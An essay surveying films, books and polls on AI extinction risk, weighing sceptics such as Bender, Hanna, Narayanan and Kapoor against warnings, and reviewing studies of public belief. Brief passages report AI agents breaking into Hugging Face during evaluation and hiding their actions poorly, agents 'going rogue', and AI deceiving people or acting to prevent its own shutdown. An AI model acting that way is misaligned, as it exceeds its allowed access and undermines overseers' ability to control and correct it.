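Critics mostly liked the film. On its page *The AI Doc*, Rotten Tomatoes counted 89% of 53 reviews as positive and said that critics found the film a balanced inquiry. Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* called it surprisingly even-handed and accessible. Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes extinction risk very seriously, thought it was brilliant. He wrote in *Movie Review* that Roher becomes frightened for simplified versions of the right reasons, but that the optimists then somewhat fool him.

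Pulliam-Moore complains that the film has too much access and not enough thought. He says Roher asks the company heads softball questions and lets both camps make extreme claims with little pushback, so the first half plays like an overlong advertisement for AI. He also regards warnings of doom as a form of marketing, as did a Dartmouth panel in *AI's Future Depends on Today's Choices*. Access to Altman was worth having. Fortune reports that another director, Lough, spent months trying to interview him and finally had an engineer build a "Sam Bot" instead. But the exchange about safety suggests that Pulliam-Moore is right that the questions were too soft.

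He prefers the third part, which he says spells out that many language models are "really just sophisticated pattern recognition machines". This settles less than he thinks, because people earlier in the film who are alarmed about AI also explain intelligence as recognising patterns, and draw the opposite conclusion. Whether such a system can make and carry out plans is a separate question, and agents that do hours of programming suggest that it can.

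Timnit Gebru, a former Google researcher who connects AI development with what she calls techno-fascism in Silicon Valley, appears only briefly. Engadget's *The AI Doc explores how we can survive an uncertain AI future* criticizes the film for including too little of her and for not digging deeply into the forces behind AI. Tallerico wanted to know who would get the digital tutors and doctors that the optimists promise. Both complaints point to a limit of the film's balance between hope and fear, which leaves no place for a critic who thinks the main problem is who owns the technology.

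Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance* goes further and argues that Harris's enthusiasm for the film is a warning sign because his earlier films were manipulative. But an endorsement is weak evidence of a film's errors. Harris's role in starting the project is a better reason for suspicion, although the producers included people who strongly disagree with him.

### Ghost in the Machine

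Valerie Veatch's *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance a day before *The AI Doc*, focuses on power and ideology. An early case study is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that was soon posting Nazi messages. Veatch then traces the history of the term "artificial intelligence" and connects it with eugenics, the movement to improve the human population through selective breeding. Her speakers are mostly philosophers, historians and cultural critics, whereas Roher relies on technologists. Bui reports that Veatch wanted a view from outside the "tech bro" community, whose account of AI Veatch considers ubiquitous.

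This supplies much of what Engadget found missing from Roher's film. A history of who holds power in Silicon Valley, and what they believe, is also relevant to the extinction argument, because two of Carlsmith's premises concern the incentives to build dangerous systems and the failure of institutions to correct them.

But the ugly origins of an idea don't show whether a machine built on it will be safe. Whether its founders are admirable or terrible, a company could build a harmless AI system or lose control of one. Tay, for example, became a Nazi chatbot against Microsoft's wishes, because the company failed to foresee what it would learn from the public. Veatch uses the episode as a warning that Silicon Valley ignored, and an alignment researcher could do much the same. *The AI Doc* features people who could explain why such failures might become more dangerous as systems improve, but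 gives them little time to do it. *Ghost in the Machine* concentrates on why the industry would carry on despite such failures.

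## Popular books that reject the extinction argument

In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna distrust the AI industry much as Valerie Veatch does. They have mocked the industry's claims on a podcast since 2022. *AI Snake Oil* (2024), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is more favorable to the technology. Both books are mostly about products that don't work and harm that AI already does, but each has a chapter arguing against fears of extinction.

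Sceptics often run three claims together:

- Current AI systems cannot do what people say they can.
- AI is unlikely to cause human extinction.
- Talk of extinction serves the companies that build AI.

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne divide the extinction argument into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. If today's systems were weak, that would be a reason to doubt that powerful ones will arrive soon, but not to think they would be safe. A company can profit from a warning whether or not the warning is true.

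### The AI Con

Bender and Hanna argue that a language model predicts the next word from patterns in a vast amount of text, and that readers imagine a mind behind the words because that is how people normally interpret language. According to a summary by Co-liberative Computing, they regard the models as "text-generating machines" with no awareness, goals or understanding. They equally dismiss "boosters", who promise a utopia, and "doomers", who fear extinction. According to Scroll.in, they see a near-religious faith in technology in both groups and think the resulting debate leaves companies in control of AI's future.

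In *The AI Con* (2025), Emily Bender and Alex Hanna title their chapter on extinction risk after HAL's most famous line, "I'm Sorry, Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That", and end the subtitle with "Why None of That Makes Sense" (contents page, Penguin Random House sample). A 2025 net.wars review reports that they accuse doomers of frightening people with "fake scenarios", and the reviewer suggests HAL and Bostrom's paperclip maximiser as examples. Both are invented, but invented scenarios can help people prepare for real dangers, as flight simulators do for pilots. HAL is also closer to the careful argument than most film machines. A sceptic who dismisses the danger because a language model has no goals must also assume that an agent built around the model can't pursue any.

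Bender and Hanna also question the doomers' sincerity. In a passage that Eye magazine quotes, they write that people who cared about humanity's future would be working to cut carbon emissions, not building ever-larger models that use more energy. This is a fair challenge to the company heads, but it doesn't apply to MIRI, which wants everyone to stop building such models. Even if the people warning of extinction were hypocrites, that would not reduce the danger.

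The publisher's description of *The AI Con* leaves out more uncertainty than anything above. On the book's Apple Books page, the answer to whether AI will take over the world is a flat "no". Carlsmith, who first put the risk at about 5%, could have answered "probably not", yet he thought the subject was worth devoting a career to.

### What the systems can now do

*The AI Con* went to press in late 2024, and its low estimate of AI's abilities looks worse now than it did then. In October 2026 OpenAI released solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics, using an average of three hours of computing per question, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #189*. Narayanan himself told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that AI now writes most code.

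*AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a September 2026 column in TechCentral.ie, argues that AI can't decide to wipe out humanity because it lacks a mind and can't reason. The claim that AI can't reason is false if reasoning means solving problems that nobody has solved before. It may be true if reasoning means having conscious thoughts, but that doesn't affect Carlsmith's argument. The column also describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as a simulation of thought that copied hacker games, but the agents still broke in.

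The claim is still true of many products. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that missed two-thirds of cases. It had done well in its developer's tests because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The most advanced systems also have limits. *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to their essays, lists an August 2026 essay with early evidence from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. That matters for an intelligence explosion, although two case studies can't show how long the limit will last.

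Other sceptical arguments don't depend on what AI can do. One is that nobody can estimate the risk. In The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz compares two forecasts. One group gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200, while a second study gave a 0.38% chance of extinction by the end of this century. The questions differ, but Véliz is right that the spread is enormous, and she concludes that "we are clueless". But someone who has no idea how big a risk is can't be confident that it is small. Véliz thinks the lower figure is probably closer, but that judgement needs a separate argument.

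Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) cites a long series of failed predictions that nuclear war, overpopulation or pollution would soon destroy civilisation. These failures are a good reason to be wary of how readily people believe such stories. But the record is bound to look reassuring, because nobody would be left to record an extinction prediction that came true.

Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* recalls that in 1942 physicists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that the reaction would lose heat too fast to sustain itself, and the bomb test went ahead three years later. The article argues that people who warn about AI should be as rigorous. But the example supports their warnings at least as much, because the physicists did the calculation before the test,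 and nobody has a comparable one for superintelligence.

### From AI Snake Oil to "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and Kapoor's chapter is a more serious challenge. Understanding AI's *Six principles for thinking about AI risk* summarizes the chapter's main points. Computing has become more general one step at a time. General-purpose computers made it unnecessary to build a new machine for each task, machine learning made it unnecessary to write new software, and with language models a request in plain English is enough. Programmers have used software to improve software for decades, so AI that improves AI is nothing new. Many skills also require slow, expensive experience of the real world, as makers of self-driving cars discovered. Finally, people owe their power more to technology than to their brains, and they will have AI on their side too.

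The book has two weak spots. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that "we're not very high up on the ladder yet", which was easier to believe in 2024, and that there is "no reason to think" AI acting alone will be more capable than people using AI. Chess is a counterexample to the second claim. In their later essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they acknowledge that a human chess player teamed with a machine can hardly do better than let the machine choose. They argue that few important tasks resemble chess. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests, and they could be proved wrong on either.

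The essay is the careful version of their case. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, and dispute only that this must give AI systems power. Before a new method affects the world, somebody has to build products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to change. Factories took about forty years to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, even if the methods improve arbitrarily fast.

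They say they are describing the median outcome and have not tried to quantify probabilities, so their forecast is compatible with a substantial risk. Someone could agree that AI will most likely spread slowly, as electricity did, and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability might be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth, before further measurements settled the question. But a speculative risk can be large. If there is a 90% chance that the true risk is zero and a 10% chance that it is 50%, the risk to plan for is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%, until somebody finds out more. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects to giving such risks low priority because they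 are speculative.

Narayanan and Kapoor first answer a weak version of the paperclip maximiser argument. They imagine a robot that is told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners, they argue, would shut it down long before giving it anything important to do. That deals with a machine too literal to understand its orders, but not with Bostrom's, which would behave during the tests. To their credit, they also discuss deception, which they call "a mere engineering problem", and note that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to catch it lying. These are real advantages, but by calling the problem "mere" they assume that the advantages will be enough.

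The essay also leaves out military AI because it needs a deeper analysis, which is a large gap in a case against catastrophe. AI Futures Project names the military, governments and the AI companies themselves as the three adopters that matter most in its own scenario. All three can adopt AI without waiting for hospitals or factories to reorganise. AI Futures Project adds that gradual change can still be dangerous, and compares it to Mount Everest, which nobody would want to ski down even though it has no sudden jumps in height.

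Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in their essay that risks come mainly from using AI systems widely, not from developing them, and that companies would give a system important work only after it had proved reliable. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still under evaluation, and nobody had given them access to anything there. That September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that they had paid too little attention to risks during development, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

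They argue that the incidents support another of their claims, that warning signs will appear early. The agents were bad at hiding what they had done, and the public found out while the agents were still far from able to do serious harm. The incidents are weaker evidence about later systems, which may be better at hiding. Few writers on either side have published such a specific list of their own mistakes.

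### Who gains from talk of extinction

The science writer Philip Ball argues at length in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, an October 2026 essay for Prospect, that the industry benefits from talk of AI's dangers. The essay's standfirst calls the danger a story "imposed by the AI industry itself". Ball argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, and have presented technical progress as inevitable, so interviewers defer to them. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a risk above 10% was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only express shock.

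Ball accepts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that many of the people giving these warnings are sincere, and he later suggests in Prospect that the companies now believe their own myth. But a technology that could end civilisation also sounds like a powerful product, so even a sincere warning can work as an advertisement.

There is good evidence that leaders of AI companies warn of danger while building their businesses. Newellstreet's *On AI Doom* quotes Sam Altman as saying in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Dario Amodei publicly agreed with a risk estimate of about 10%, according to O'Connell's *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* (2026). On 12 September 2026, Amodei warned that AI agents might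 take over much of the internet within a year. About two months later, his company, Anthropic, listed its shares on the stock market, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #195*.

Other warnings fit the theory badly. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Coxon resigned and then pledged to donate his shares. MIRI's proposed ban would end the companies' main business. The story is also older than the companies. Bostrom published his paperclip example twelve years before OpenAI existed, and Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of superintelligence to Cold War strategists in the 1950s. Ball himself mentions Bostrom and a longer tradition of stories about intelligent machines, so "exploited" would be more accurate than "imposed".

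Some of the evidence could support either side. Altman and Elon Musk have backed calls to slow AI down, which might protect the public or shield the leading companies from competitors. According to Singal's *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, OpenAI announced in November that it would not release its latest model because of safety concerns. Withholding the model costs OpenAI sales, but it also makes the model sound powerful.

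None of this settles how likely extinction is, because whether a warning is true doesn't depend on whether the person giving it profits. Burglars exist even though alarm companies profit from fear of them, and a preacher who gives away everything he owns because he thinks the world is about to end can still be wrong. *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, part of Yudkowsky and Soares's online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, makes the same point about arguing over executives' schemes.

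Motives do affect how much a warning should count. Suppose you put the risk at 10%. If a company head would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way, and you should stay at 10%. If a researcher is three times as likely to resign when the danger is real as when it isn't, their resignation should move you to 25%. That is too high if the researcher is only repeating what colleagues believe, and Ball is right that journalists rarely ask where the numbers come from.

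He says in the Prospect essay that the real counter-argument concerns the framing, not the probabilities. But better framing can't make a dangerous machine safe, and his title is as unqualified a prediction as Yudkowsky and Soares's. He makes better use of the point about framing in his earlier article, on how reports that OpenAI's agents had "gone rogue" drew attention away from the company. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. The criticism is fair, and OpenAI's conduct is also an example of the institutional carelessness that the extinction argument warns about.

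### Obsolete

The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *Obsolete* (2026), denies that AI must be either "an existing harm or existential threat". The book's subtitle describes a trillion-dollar race "to replace us", which connects the two. In his newsletter, also called Obsolete, he writes that the default path leads to dystopia or doom, "depending on whether Silicon Valley's machines do as they're told". If the machines obey, their owners no longer need anyone else's labour, but if the machines disobey, the owners lose power along with everyone else.

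This keeps the part of Carlsmith's argument that Bender and Hanna's readers should find easy to accept, that companies have strong incentives to build systems that replace people. Lovely also addresses questions that a popular account can easily skip, such as how a language model could take over the world and why it would want to. He asks whether science fiction distracts people from present harms. Bender and Hanna treat this distraction as a fact about hype, and researchers have since tested it in an experiment. He also asks whether "the bubble" will save us. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the extinction thesis as speculation amplified by a financial bubble, but AI could survive a crash, as the internet survived the dot-com crash.

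"Dystopia or doom" leaves out the outcome Narayanan and Kapoor consider most likely, that AI turns out fairly well without drastic action. Lovely applies the phrase only to the default path, though, and says his research made him more hopeful about changing course. Part of the left has moved in his direction. In September, The Nation, whose book imprint co-published *Obsolete*, ran Futrelle's (2026) *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, which called for fear and aggressive regulation.

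The remedies are harder to combine than the worries. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that making powerful AI widely available prevents a few companies from controlling it, but would also make a superintelligence harder to contain. Restricting it to a few developers has the opposite effects. Lovely supports a campaign to freeze AI, which held a national walkout on 20 October 2026. A freeze would avoid the choice between wide and restricted access for as long as it lasted.

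## What popular treatments do to public belief

A freeze on AI would need wide public support, and books such as *Obsolete* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are partly attempts to win it. Research on popular treatments mostly measures whether people believe the risk is real, rather than whether they understand the argument or act on it. Someone can believe that AI threatens humanity without knowing any of the argument's premises, just as many people believe that smoking causes cancer without knowing how. Someone else can understand the argument and reject it, or accept it and do nothing.

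### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarised the book's case in 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, including that models trained on human text might be easier to align. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience at a public talk before and after it. They asked for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People answered anonymously on their phones by choosing one of seven ranges, and the analysis used the midpoint of each range. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, 129 answered before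 the talk and 113 after it, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

The mean estimate among those 89 rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, but a median of this kind can only jump from one range to the next. Most people (61%) gave the same answer twice. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 raised it. If rises and falls were equally likely, 29 or more rises would occur about once in 17,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation.

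The people who moved most were those who said they had known least:

| Had heard or read about the argument | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The last row contains two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the objections, but they also call the evidence for a downward trend weak. The first three rows are more interesting, though the survey asked about familiarity only after the talk. People who had just heard a lot of new material might well have decided that they had known only a little before. If so, the talk would have affected which row people were in, and part of the pattern would appear even if actual prior knowledge made no difference.

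The study had no control group, so nobody knows how the same people would have answered after an hour of thinking about AI without Soares. They had just heard him argue for high numbers and may have felt some pressure to report one. Soares and the moderator wrote the paper, so both had an interest in the evening having worked, though that is no reason to doubt the count. Nobody surveyed the audience again a month later, so the rise could have faded within days. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who took that survey was 4.4 points, not 6.4.

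The audience was also unrepresentative of the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. These people had chosen to attend a talk on why everyone will die, and a sceptical audience might have changed its views less, or in the other direction.

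The share who felt very or completely confident in their estimate rose from 17% to 28%, and people whose estimates rose tended to gain confidence. Kestin and Soares take this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs. But a good speaker can also leave listeners confident about an argument they have misunderstood. The survey didn't ask about the content of the argument, such as whether it requires a conscious machine, so its results don't show whether listeners understood it. The audience didn't fully adopt the book's view, since their average estimate of 57% was far below the "upward of 90%" in MIRI's essay.

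### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other fears

Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna worry that if warnings of extinction succeed, they will draw attention away from harm that AI already does. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Some specialists share this view. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, an interviewee says the wonderful stories in books like Nick Bostrom's make their subject easy to talk about but don't make it the greatest risk.

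In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk draws attention away from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Three groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

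Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines. Its last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the adjustment, three or four would come out positive by chance alone at the usual 5% threshold.

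| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate harm is likely | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
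| Immediate harm would matter | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A change of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 people in every 100 moving up by one point while the rest stay put. That is a modest effect, but people saw only five headlines. Most ratings of immediate harm rose slightly, when they should have fallen if extinction headlines distracted people from it. The exception was a fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought AI was both more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm and more likely to do so.

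This is much better evidence than the Harvard survey, because participants were randomly assigned what to read. It counts strongly against the simple claim that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry. Gilardi told the University of Zurich, in *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that the debate shouldn't be "either-or".

The critics could reply that they were thinking of editors, funders and politicians, not the general public. A reader can worry about two things at once, but a newspaper has one front page and a legislature has time for only a few bills. Experiments on members of the public provide little evidence about whether decision-makers neglect biased software because they are busy with superintelligence. The experiments also measured opinions straight after people saw a few headlines. A two-hour film, or a month in which extinction leads the news,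 might have a different effect.

### What people take from films

No comparable experiment supports the common belief that *The Terminator* made people afraid of AI. Many people have seen such films. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of the AI films on a list. In another survey they cite, 58% said they got information about AI from films, television and social media, a category that includes AI researchers' own posts as well as fiction.

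In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues studied Americans using focus groups and an online survey. They found that knowledge of AI was patchy. People who thought entertainment showed AI realistically were more likely to imagine it as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people.

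Cave, Coughlan and Dihal (2019) asked people in Britain about eight common stories about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) report in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* that people saw more benefit than risk in only two of the eight, including the story in which AI makes life easier. So even some of the hopeful stories produced more worry than excitement. Because the survey recorded how people reacted when a researcher described a story to them, it can't show whether they were worried before they first met the story, or where the worry came from.

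The same difficulty affects any survey that finds more fear among people who watch more films about AI. Frightened people may seek out frightening films. A person who already expects a robot uprising will also find *The Terminator* more realistic, so the fear could have come first in Nader and colleagues' survey. Or something else may cause both the viewing and the fear. Suppose that half the people in a survey follow technology closely. Of these, 80% have seen a certain film and 60% worry about AI. In the other half, 40% have seen it and 30% worry. Suppose also that the film has no effect, and that viewers and non-viewers within each half are equally likely to worry. A pollster who does not separate the two halves will still find that 50% of viewers worry, compared with only 37.5% of non-viewers.

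Personality could work in the same way. Brauner and colleagues mention research in China and Germany that linked fear of AI to neuroticism, a general tendency to feel anxious. Also, when nearly everyone has seen a film, the few who haven't are an unusual comparison group. A researcher could avoid most of these problems by showing the film to a random half of the volunteers and questioning everyone some weeks later.

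Audiences also don't accept everything they watch. *Popular culture and genetics; friend, foe or something more complex?* reviews research that found viewers used fiction selectively and usually remembered that it was fiction. In *Centering Public Perceptions on Translating AI Into Clinical Practice*, a member of a British focus group on AI in medicine said he had probably first come across AI in Schwarzenegger's films, and that they had represented a fantasy world to him. If his reaction is typical, films may have made the danger easier to dismiss as well as to imagine.

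Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, brought up *The Terminator* when a reporter asked him about AI for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). "People relate to that," he said. But his main worry was that driverless trucks would take his job, which doesn't happen in any of the *Terminator* films. The film gave him a way to talk about his unease, but it wasn't necessarily the source.

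### Before and after Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon's resignation post of 8 September 2026 came close to being a natural experiment on how a popular warning affects public belief. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives in a race toward self-improving superintelligence. The post received 150 million views, though one user can produce several, and few warnings about AI have spread so widely. Afterwards, the Los Angeles Times reported, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded a ban on superintelligence, and Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, asked for a special session of Congress. By 19 September the public radio programme On the Media had an episode called *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (2026).

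The post contained very little argument. Readers learned what the people building AI believe, but had to take the reasons on trust. That is sensible up to a point, since people routinely rely on specialists' opinions about bridges and medicines. But a reader whom Coxon persuaded has learned that some insiders are frightened, and may still not know why a machine would want power.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that insider testimony moves the public more than arguments do. More senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023, and the 2026 warning differed in its reach and political context, but not obviously in its argument. In May 2023, for instance, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who are about as authoritative as insiders get, signed a statement that put extinction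 from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war.

Polling from the time shows no lasting effect. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That November, six months after the statement, YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults the same question, and the figure was 43%. MarketingProfs reported that it had fallen to 36% by the end of 2024. The question is a little ambiguous, because people can answer it according to how likely extinction is or how bad it would be, but it was equally ambiguous in each poll.

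Just after Coxon's post, on 13–15 September, the research firm Public First questioned 2,064 Americans for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Common Dreams used the 63% total in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. A Polish report, Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, described the same 63% as seeing a serious threat, although many of them had answered "moderate". Joseph Carlsmith, who estimates the risk at a little over 10%, could have given that answer too. Results from Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain were similar. According to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), the combined share for those three answers ranged from 55% to 65% across the six countries.

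Politico's question has no earlier reading to set beside it, so the 63% can't show a change. Where rough comparisons exist, they mostly show that the public was already worried:

- In October 2026, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reported a figure that sounds new. But in August 2023, according to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans already said that AI could someday threaten humanity's existence.
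- In the AP-NORC poll that featured Theusch, 64% said AI was developing too fast. In May, before the post, Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) had put it at 71%. In March, Blue Rose Research (2026) found 57%, or 67% if you leave out people who weren't sure.
- The day after Coxon resigned, the firm Data for Progress released a survey in which 68% of likely voters supported a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported. Most of those people must have answered before they could have read him.

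Different firms asked these questions in different words, so small differences between their results mean nothing. But if the post had transformed opinion, the polls should show a clearer change. Worry was also already growing. In December 2025, 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, seven points more than two years earlier, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. Before the post, Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 73% in 2025. Some of September's worry would have existed without Coxon's post, and some may have come from the summer's break-ins by AI agents.

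YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. The rise can't be credited to the post, because the two readings are three years apart. Both groups had heard much the same warnings from much the same insiders, but they had heard different politicians. Sanders wanted a ban, while President Trump, according to Interia, called the fears a hoax. People may therefore take their view of AI partly from their own political side, and not only from the arguments or the insiders' testimony. The divide isn't complete, though, since in Politico's poll 17% of each camp thought humanity's destruction almost certain.

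Two kinds of study could do better. To compare testimony with argument, researchers could give some people the same warning attributed to different people, such as a researcher who has just resigned or a philosopher, and give others the premises with no name attached. To measure the effect of an event, pollsters need to question the same people before and after it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed a panel of 1,330 Americans in February and March and reached 1,241 of them again in June and July. Both rounds came before the post, so they would make a good baseline for a third round.

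### Belief without the argument

Understanding is the least studied of the three outcomes. A survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, came closest to measuring it by testing what Americans know about current systems. Just under half correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer knew that it can act to prevent its own shutdown. Both facts bear directly on the extinction argument, but someone can know them without being able to explain why a machine with a harmless goal would resist being switched off. That explanation is the part of the argument that popular works most often replace with hatred or fear.

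Some people also think AI will probably destroy humanity but never surpass human intelligence. In October 2025, a YouGov survey of 1,770 adults for Yahoo found that 53% thought AI would probably destroy humanity one day, according to Android Central (2025). In the same survey, 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. Those shares add up to 114%, so at least 14% of people must have held both views. The two views are consistent, because people could destroy humanity with AI that is no cleverer than they are. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in September that more Americans worry about people using AI to harm others than about AI doing so on its own. But people who hold both views accept the conclusion of the careful argument while doubting its main premise, that AI will surpass human intelligence.

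Some groups that know more about AI are more worried about it, and others are less worried. At the end of 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about human extinction, compared with 36% overall. But when Brauner and colleagues had 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public rate scenarios, the experts saw less risk and more benefit. The first result is based on self-reported knowledge and the second on working in the field, and neither measures whether someone can follow the argument.

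Even people who think AI is likely to cause human extinction rarely treat it as a top political issue. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. In the poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not name AI, which leaves about 2% who did both. So about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely put AI among their top two issues, hardly more than the 6% among all voters.

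Evidence about how people act comes mostly from their own reports. After the September warnings, almost one in four Britons told the polling firm Opinium that they had stopped using AI or were using it less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. People often misreport their own habits, and usage records would show whether they did here. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments included a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to real behaviour, but their article concentrates on the ratings. Even if the Britons' answers are accurate, using AI less does almost nothing about the danger Coxon described, which comes from what companies build.

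## Which works bring people into AI safety research

People who have changed careers to work on AI safety often mention a book or a blog, but in surveys they give more credit to groups, advisers and friends.

The newest detailed figures come from Asya Bergal's *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), although the survey behind them dates from 2023. Bergal works at Coefficient Giving, the new name of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Her team asked 329 people who worked on global catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, for the four most important influences on their careers. These were some of the common answers:

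| Influence | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |

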